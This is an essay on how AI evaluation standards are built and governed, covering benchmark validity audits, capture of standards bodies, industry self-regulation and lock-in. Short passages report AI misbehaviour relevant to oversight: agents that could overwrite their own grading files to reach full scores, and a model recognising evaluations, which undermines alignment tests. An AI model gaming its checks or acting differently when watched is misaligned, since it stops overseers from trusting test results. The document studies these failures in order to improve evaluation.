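Many authors also chose questions partly because they were easy to get, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to see. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

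The percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and many tests for dangerous abilities are released this way.

A benchmark for AI agents can go wrong in more ways, because the evaluator has to build an environment for the agent to work in and then decide whether the agent succeeded. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist with two main conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the evaluator records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they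 checked, seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some requests are impossible, and leaving everything unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | The agent can overwrite the files that check its work | An agent can score 100% without completing any task |
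| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The checks vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, web-browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | A command in the log counts as an attack even if it never ran | Correcting this and another fault removed 33 points of overestimation |

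An agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. Whether such an error is dangerous depends on what the test is for. CVE-Bench overstated agents' hacking ability, which would cause a false alarm in a safety test. A fault like OSWorld's could hide a real ability. Zhu and colleagues picked the ten benchmarks for popularity and variety, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for all agent benchmarks.

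Tests of safe behaviour have similar problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of these four, the models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so the scores barely distinguish the models.

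The fourth, HarmBench, still separates them, but its score combines different kinds of harm. Of the 398 items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text, while 123 concern cybercrime or chemical and biological harm. A model that fails every copyright item and passes everything else scores 75%, the same as a model that fails 100 of the 123 more dangerous items and passes everything else.

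Stewart and colleagues also tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain how 81 AI models answered. A statistical model with three separate tendencies (for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and copyright) predicted held-out answers clearly better than any with one. The average may still summarise several behaviours fairly, but a company can't use it to show that its model is safe on a particular one.

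Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* addresses the reliability of agents, which most benchmarks leave out. Its twelve measures cover whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe failures. The researchers adapted these ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

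They also found that mistakes in τ-bench's answer key made agents look worse at judging their own accuracy, because an agent that is rightly confident appears overconfident when the key is wrong. When they removed the known mistakes, almost every agent's predictability score improved. The comment gives no failure rate for benchmarks in general, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

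These audits are evidence against leaving test design to practice, but researchers also carried them out without being ordered to. They found the faults in one another's work and wrote down how to avoid them, and some benchmark designers have begun to use the advice. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on scientific problems, goes through the checklist part by part and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

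### Do popular benchmarks cover the risks in the EU Code?

An authority can start from the risk rather than from the available questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well six widely discussed benchmarks cover the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled 597 of them using the Code's lists of model abilities and tendencies, and the researchers used those labels to choose a language model to label the rest. They then decided which abilities and tendencies contribute to each risk.

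| Risk in the Code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these threats |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber abilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

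The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because it consists mostly of questions about bias and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). A wrong answer to an ordinary exam question counted as a hallucination, and a question with two labels could count twice. Judged by the last column, the benchmarks barely cover any of the four risks.

The low figures also need to be interpreted with caution. The Code doesn't say which abilities lead to which risk, so the researchers made that part of the mapping themselves. They also left out specialist and confidential tests, such as those by METR and Apollo Research. The six didn't include tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although the researchers' survey of company documents had found OpenAI and Anthropic using them. The company's virus questions would have been left out for the same reason. Prandi and colleagues reply that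 confidential tests give the public no evidence of compliance.

The comparison does show one advantage of designed rules, which is that an official list of risks makes gaps in a test easier to notice. Before the Code, nobody had such a list to compare with a huge collection of questions that contained only 17 on weapons of mass destruction. But the Code only lists the risks and leaves developers to choose the tests.

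### A missed danger looks like a pass

The case for letting practice lead depends heavily on the example of the internet, where use exposed bad standards quickly. If two mail servers interpret a protocol differently, a message doesn't arrive, and their owners soon know that something is wrong. But if the virus questions leave out the skill that matters, a dangerous model scores below 60%, which looks exactly like a correct result for a safe model, and the company launches it.

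Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and the test catches six of them with no false alarms. The company sees 94 passes and cannot tell from the results which four are dangerous. If somebody then changes the test so that it catches only three, 97 models pass and no customer complains.

A company whose launch is delayed by a false alarm has every reason to look for a mistake in the test. Commercial experience is therefore likely to correct errors that make a test too strict sooner than errors that make it too lenient. A method may stay in use for years partly because it rarely delays a launch.

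Evaluators can't easily solve this by testing more thoroughly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model's performance depends so much on which examples and prompts are used that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that it cannot do something dangerous. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts on the goals its developers intended. If the model had recognised the tests without saying so, its good behaviour would have looked like a pass.

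The contrast with the internet isn't absolute. An encryption protocol can deliver messages perfectly while an attacker reads them unnoticed, which is one reason researchers checked the design of TLS 1.3 mathematically before the IETF published it. And some AI failures are obvious, such as when an AI agent books a traveller on the wrong flight. The important difference is whether the people using a standard would notice that it had failed, and for the gravest AI risks they probably wouldn't until too late.

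### Incidents, replication and joint testing

Defenders of the bottom-up route can reply that evaluators have other ways to discover mistakes, such as learning from incidents. The Princeton researchers credit aviation's anonymous reporting system with enormous safety gains and want AI evaluators to collect structured reports in the same way.

Learning from incidents should work for common failures. In the customer-service tests, the most frequent violations were wrong charges and refunds, which real customers would report. It works badly for a homemade virus, where the first informative incident may be the disaster itself. Even ten years without an attack can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a risk of roughly one in four each year. If the chance of an attack were 26% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of ten years without one (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

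Researchers can replicate a benchmark's results without waiting for anyone to be hurt. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, using the official code. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's behaviour and labels each as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches).

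About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The benchmarks also ranked models differently. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. The tests measure different behaviour, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either is invalid. But AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusal from failure, so a model can look safe because it is unable to complete the task.

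Testing more models also corrected one of the researchers' own early results. In their first seven models, better results on AgentHarm seemed to go with worse results on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

All of this was possible because the questions and code were public, but it wouldn't be safe to publish them for a test about growing viruses. An exact repeat of a test also has the same omissions as the original. Comparing the test with a more direct measure, such as a laboratory trial, is more informative, but these trials are slow, and the models may be out of date by the time the results appear.

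In joint testing, several institutes test the same model under the same protocol and compare scores. Like the IETF's two-program test, joint testing can expose an ambiguous protocol, but not a danger that every institute misses.

The organisers could fix this by including a model whose abilities they already know. The agent that did nothing on τ-bench was such a check. It had no ability, so any score above zero exposed a fault in the test. For the opposite check, the organisers could train a model to have, and conceal, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. An institute that missed the skill would learn of its mistake as soon as the organisers announced the answer. Success would show only that evaluators can find a planted skill, though, and a real one might be better hidden.

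### How to measure a standard's effect on quality

No published study compares the quality of bottom-up and top-down AI evaluation standards. In a January 2026 report for NIST, Lane proposes a way to measure what AI standards achieve, but writes that nobody has applied it to AI standards or to standards more generally. The audits of benchmarks cover only tests that came from practice. The commissioned European standards on subjects such as accuracy and robustness are unfinished, so they have no failure rate to compare with the seven in ten for benchmarks.

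Lane's method begins with a theory of change, a written account in five stages of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits. For a standard on virus tests, the inputs would be the experts' time and existing research, the activities would be drafting and trials, and the output would be the published protocol. The outcome would be evaluators using the protocol, and the goal would be fewer dangerous models passing. Counting meetings and documents measures only the first three stages. Use is harder to measure, but researchers can look at downloads, surveys and citations, and compare published test reports with the protocol's text.

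Researchers then need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Lane notes that the right comparison may be with a different standard rather than with none, and a test of the two routes would need that kind of comparison. Suppose 40 evaluation teams each examine five models with a planted skill and five without. Half the teams, chosen at random, use a protocol that practitioners wrote, and the other half use one that an authority commissioned. Each half has 100 chances to find the skill. If teams using the practitioners' protocol find it 80 times and the others find it 65 times, with equally few false alarms, the practitioners' protocol is probably better.

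That would still be a result about two documents. The practitioners might have had better writers or an extra year. To learn anything about the routes, researchers would need many pairs of standards on similar subjects, which don't exist in AI evaluation.

Without random assignment, researchers can sometimes compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold, such as the revenue limit in New York's RAISE Act. But very few developers of advanced models are close to that limit, and Lane accepts that some evaluations will be impossible because there are too few cases.

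Progress toward the ultimate goals may also take years to appear. In agricultural research, which Lane uses for comparison, returns most commonly arrived after 11 to 20 years. The quality of tests should change sooner, but researchers can detect the change only if they know how good the tests were before. Lane therefore recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect. Researchers still have a year before Europe's high-risk duties begin.

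## Capture: who controls the standard

Better data would help evaluators who want an accurate test, but some people who influence a standard may not want one. The company with the 100 virus questions would gain from a test that its model is likely to pass, and a spy agency could gain from a flaw that only it knows about.

### Four ways to gain control

Suppose a committee is about to write a standard for virus tests, and the company wants it to choose multiple-choice questions over an eight-week laboratory trial. The company could send five employees to the meetings, while a public-health charity can afford to send one. It could pay for the research the committee relies on. It could refuse to let outsiders run the laboratory trial on its unreleased models, so that the committee has good evidence only for the cheaper multiple-choice test. Or it might not need to do anything, because the few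 people who know how to write a virus test already work for it and sincerely prefer the method they know.

Seats, money, access and expertise are separate channels of influence, so closing one can leave the others open. A top-down process is more exposed to a contest over seats because it usually has a committee with the power to decide. An open process can face a similar problem, as the IETF did when companies came to supply most of its participants. But when a standard develops through use, a company can often gain more influence by controlling what others can test. Money and expertise matter on both routes.

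### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena became a de facto standard for comparing language models without any committee. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and companies quote their rank when they launch a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

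Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version of a model is equally good. In a safety test, where lower scores are better, the company would pick the lowest. Suppose it prepares 27 versions of its model, each with a true success rate of 66%, and tests each on 100 fresh virus questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.7 points, and the lowest of the 27 is on average about two standard errors below the true rate, at 56% or 57%. The company could report only that version and stay under its 60% line.

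Developers also received very unequal amounts of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models that anyone can download shared 29.7%. The data are valuable for training. In one experiment, a model trained on a mixture that was 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its contests on a related test, against 23.5% for a model trained without any.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed parts of the study, arguing that developers were free to submit as many versions as they wanted and that new votes after a release soon correct a lucky score. The study doesn't show that any developer set out to control the leaderboard. The site probably had a reason to offer private tests, because a leaderboard without the best-known models would attract fewer visitors.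 That dependence gave the large developers influence over the leaderboard even though they had no formal role in running it.

### Who sits on Europe's committee?

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act standards, came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that they form part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

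The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics on whom the experts represented. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants also must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission argued that drafts have no legal effect until it cites the finished standard, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

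The Commission had one figure to counter the complaint, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right. A committee might have 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from elsewhere. An analyst who groups the consultants with industry would find a 55% majority for business. If the consultants could instead call themselves independent on a questionnaire, the results would show a 60% majority for everybody else. Settling the matter would require knowing who the consultants' clients are, which is part of what the complaint asked for.

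Headcounts also don't show who does the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds some of this work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, though these sums cover standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still hinder such organisations.

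The Commission also defended industry's large role, saying that drafting needs technical expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but they also make capture through expertise hard to prevent. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and EU governments or the European Parliament can object afterwards. But reviewers who compare a standard with the law are more likely to catch a clause that contradicts it than to notice that the committee left out a test none of its members wanted to run.

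The Ombudsman's November 2026 request for more openness may lead to better figures. For now, the evidence shows that the committee is opaque and has many industry members, but not that industry controls it.

### A back door in an American standard

Government agencies can also capture a standard. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, which encryption needs so that attackers can't guess its keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, had promoted one of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

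The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce the output, and multiplies *P* by *s* to produce its next secret. Working out *s* from the output is practically impossible. But whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could multiply the output by *d*:

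*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result is the generator's next secret, which lets the person predict every later number. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an eavesdropper can try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities.

NIST published the two points in its standard without explaining how they were chosen. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that the points could hide a back door. They could not tell whether anyone knew *d*, and NIST left the method in its standard.

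In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. That month, NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from a draft revision of its guidance. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

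NIST's outside advisory committee examined the affair in 2014 and concluded that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. An authority had written the standard and the public had been able to comment on it, but these safeguards were not enough because NIST relied on an agency that knew more than it did and had a second interest in the result.

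Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw because NIST had published the method. Nobody outside government can check the classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director has a central role in those tests too.

### The industry's plan for a standards body

In 2026 the largest American developers began planning an organisation of their own. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set out the idea on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. The body would test companies including Google DeepMind. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire excellent engineers and pay for large-scale testing.

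The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "frontier-class", regardless of where it was made or whether people could download it. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter.

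Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

This staged route has a short first stage. It would give the company with the virus questions an outside pass mark, which no existing American law does. But the 30-day limit would rule out an eight-week laboratory trial unless the developer handed over its model much earlier, so the body would have to rely mainly on computer tests.

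The body would develop its first tests in consultation with developers, then later build tests independently and keep them secret from developers. The early tests would therefore be the easiest for them to capture, and the apparent success of those tests would be the reason for making the scheme compulsory.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis wanted a body that answered to the US government and had a board with an independent majority. He hoped it would be operating by the end of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

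A federal version seemed possible for a time. Lawfare had published a similar idea in April, and Google adopted the FINRA structure in its own policy framework in June. Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator on the same model, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal.

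The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead by themselves with a standards body they had been discussing for some time. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

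In a Chinese summary of that story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 adds that the White House had told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government got further involved. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors.

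The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Membership was also unsettled. The group expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of downloadable models, though their later models might qualify. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would make it harder for such developers to compete.

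The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, though the most recent reports on it date from late September. On 29 September, six companies signed another voluntary arrangement, a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories included Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and the three companies behind the authority. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the accord as a decision to stick to self-regulation.

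The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. Each company has until the end of that month to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the planned authority, or anyone else, has certified any.

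### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organisation with legal powers, and American law requires almost every firm that deals in shares for the public to join it. Members fund it, mainly through fees based on their income, staff and trading. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel a firm that breaks the rules. Industry representatives sit on its board, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber them.

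The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. When FINRA wants to change a rule, it normally must file the proposal with the SEC, which asks for public comments and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority, as reported in September |
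|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | No public details |
| Who governs | A board with a majority from outside the industry | A board with an independent majority | Possible leaders under discussion; no reported rule on the majority |
| Who supervises the rules | The SEC | The US government | Nobody in government |
| Must companies join? | Yes, by law | Not at first; later, to release a frontier model in the US | Not settled |
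| What happens to a company that fails | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no US release for the model | Not announced |

The company plan lacks the two features that give FINRA its power. A broker who dislikes FINRA's rules must follow them or leave the business, but a developer could apparently stay out of the authority and keep selling its models. And if the authority's members agreed on a lenient virus test, no agency could reject it.

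### What FINRA's record shows

Even with legal powers and a supervisor, FINRA has had mixed results. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

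*Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examined the procedure that lets brokers have customer complaints removed from their records. Brokers who had complaints removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the procedure had apparently hidden useful warnings. FINRA later tightened its removal rules, with the SEC's approval.

These figures don't show that FINRA does worse than a government agency would, because nobody can observe the same brokers under direct SEC regulation. The SEC itself missed Bernard Madoff's fraud despite repeated warnings. FINRA published the records that let outsiders find the problem. An AI authority that kept its test results confidential would be much harder to assess.

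FINRA's powers also face a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress can't simply copy FINRA for AI. Proposals for an "AI FINRA" often give one body the power to write standards, accredit auditors, inspect developers and judge disputes, and each function raises different constitutional questions. A purely voluntary authority may avoid most of these questions, but only because it couldn't compel anyone.

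### Does it matter who pays?

The leading objection to industry funding draws on the example of credit ratings. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes this as the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

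*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides an unusually good test of the effect. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In those years, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

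ARI, a critic of self-regulation, wants government to have the final say on safety standards because developers have already broken promises, and it wants penalties that don't depend on political whims. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, as it did in the study of the leaderboard, but a common standard could still favour the companies that wrote it. For example, if every developer had to pay for a $5 million laboratory trial, Google could easily afford it, but a small rival might give up.

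Supporters reply that public money would be too slow or too scarce. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that a FINRA-style body could pay for evaluators and equipment from members' fees without waiting for Congress to approve a budget each year. Its larger budget could also help it hire experts whom government agencies struggle to afford. Supporters can also point out that FINRA combines industry money with a board majority from outside the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations piece warns that such a majority may not be enough, because the outside members' interests can shift over time.

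An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that industry can pay for audits without controlling the results. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

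The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also involved a measurement that a second team could repeat, and AI evaluations are harder to repeat. But it reveals a weakness in the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors, at about the same cost.

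### Separating the money

The Council on Foreign Relations piece, by former NSA and NIST officials and a digital policy specialist, proposes dividing the work by function. The first is writing specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Funding for this should come only from neutral, non-industry sources, so that companies don't fund the rules that will govern them. Industry would pay for the second, shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. The third, evaluation, would be separate from the other two.

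For the virus test, a publicly funded group would write the protocol and set the pass mark. Developers would pay for the secure computers and the software. An evaluator independent of both would run the test and report the score. Vinh Nguyen, who co-wrote the proposal, told Lawfare that evaluation needs to be independent so that companies, governments and the public all have the same information.

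This arrangement would make it hard for the company to buy a lenient pass mark, but it would not decide who gets access to the models. Developers grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time, and OpenAI can still request redactions from its new outside assessors. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access have a reason to avoid offending it, even if someone else pays them. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

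*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid unresolved questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid partly because so few people can do the work. Candidates for scientific adviser to the planned authority reportedly included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. METR evaluates Anthropic's models, so Barnes would be advising an authority that Anthropic helped to found and that might certify METR's competitors. Christiano would have ties to a developer, the government's testing centre and the authority. These conflicts could arise without either person doing anything improper. A strict ban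 on such ties would exclude some of the people best able to spot a bad test. Requiring advisers to declare their interests and stay out of decisions about their own organisations would keep most of their expertise available.

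## Lock-in: how hard a standard is to change

A captured or mistaken standard does less harm if its users can replace it quickly. But the company with the 100 virus questions might know of a better test and still keep the old one because its staff are used to it, its software is built around it, or a law refers to it.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur devised the best-known model of this process. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) examined what happens when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, a property called increasing returns. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

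Suppose evaluation teams choose between two test formats, A and B, one team at a time, and can't switch later. Half the teams get a value of 10 from A and 6 from B because A suits their work better, and the other half get the reverse. Each team that adopts a format adds 0.5 to its value for later teams, because they have more scores to compare with theirs and more software to share.

At first every team picks the format that suits it. The teams arrive in random order, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one each time with equal probability. A team that prefers B gives up 4 by choosing A, so it switches only when 0.5 times A's lead is more than 4, which first happens at a lead of 9. From then on every team chooses A, and the lead only grows. B wins in the same way if it gets 9 ahead.

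To find how long this takes, let *T*(*d*) be the average number of further adoptions when the lead is *d*:

- The next adoption moves the lead up or down by one, so *T*(*d*) = 1 + ½*T*(*d* + 1) + ½*T*(*d* − 1).
- Nothing remains to be decided at a lead of 9 either way, so *T*(9) = *T*(−9) = 0.
- The formula *T*(*d*) = 81 − *d*² fits both conditions, because the average of (*d* + 1)² and (*d* − 1)² is *d*² + 1.
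- The teams start level, so the average is *T*(0) = 81 adoptions.

If lock-in took exactly 81 adopters, the winning format would have 45 and the losing format 36. Nobody could have predicted the winner at the start, and the winning format's own qualities would not explain its success.

Reversing the outcome gets more expensive with time. When A's lead reaches 9, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would bring back the teams that prefer B. At a lead of 50, the subsidy would have to be more than 21.

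The formats in this example are equally good overall, but teams can also settle on the worse one. Suppose A is worth 10 to every team at the start and B is worth 6, but each adoption of A adds only 0.1 to its value, while each adoption of B would add 0.5. The first team chooses A, and so does every team after it. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 56 if the same teams had chosen it. No team wants to be the first to adopt B, because it would get only 6.

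The model leaves out several ways to escape lock-in. Its teams never look ahead, and nobody owns B or could profit by paying the first teams to try it. A real evaluation team can also use both formats. The 500th published score on a benchmark probably adds less to the benchmark's value than the fifth did, and Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out.

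### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY typewriter keyboard is the most famous supposed example of lock-in. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the letters so that the metal bars that struck the paper would jam less often. Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling other layouts.

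Touch typing then developed on Remington's keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Rival makers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David called QWERTY "the wrong system" and cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s, in which retraining typists on a layout patented by August Dvorak reportedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

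Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They discussed the Navy study again in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In that study, 14 typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard sped up by 75%, while 18 typists who took further training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the starting scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

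A 1956 government study by Earle Strong reached the opposite conclusion. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Because each group had only ten people, the study is better evidence against a huge advantage for Dvorak than against a small one.

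A small advantage might not justify switching anyway. In a 1973 study that Reason describes, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. At that rate, a typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing, or two years of full-time work, to recover the training time. Anyone who already knew QWERTY would be sensible to stay with it, even if a beginner would do better to learn Dvorak.

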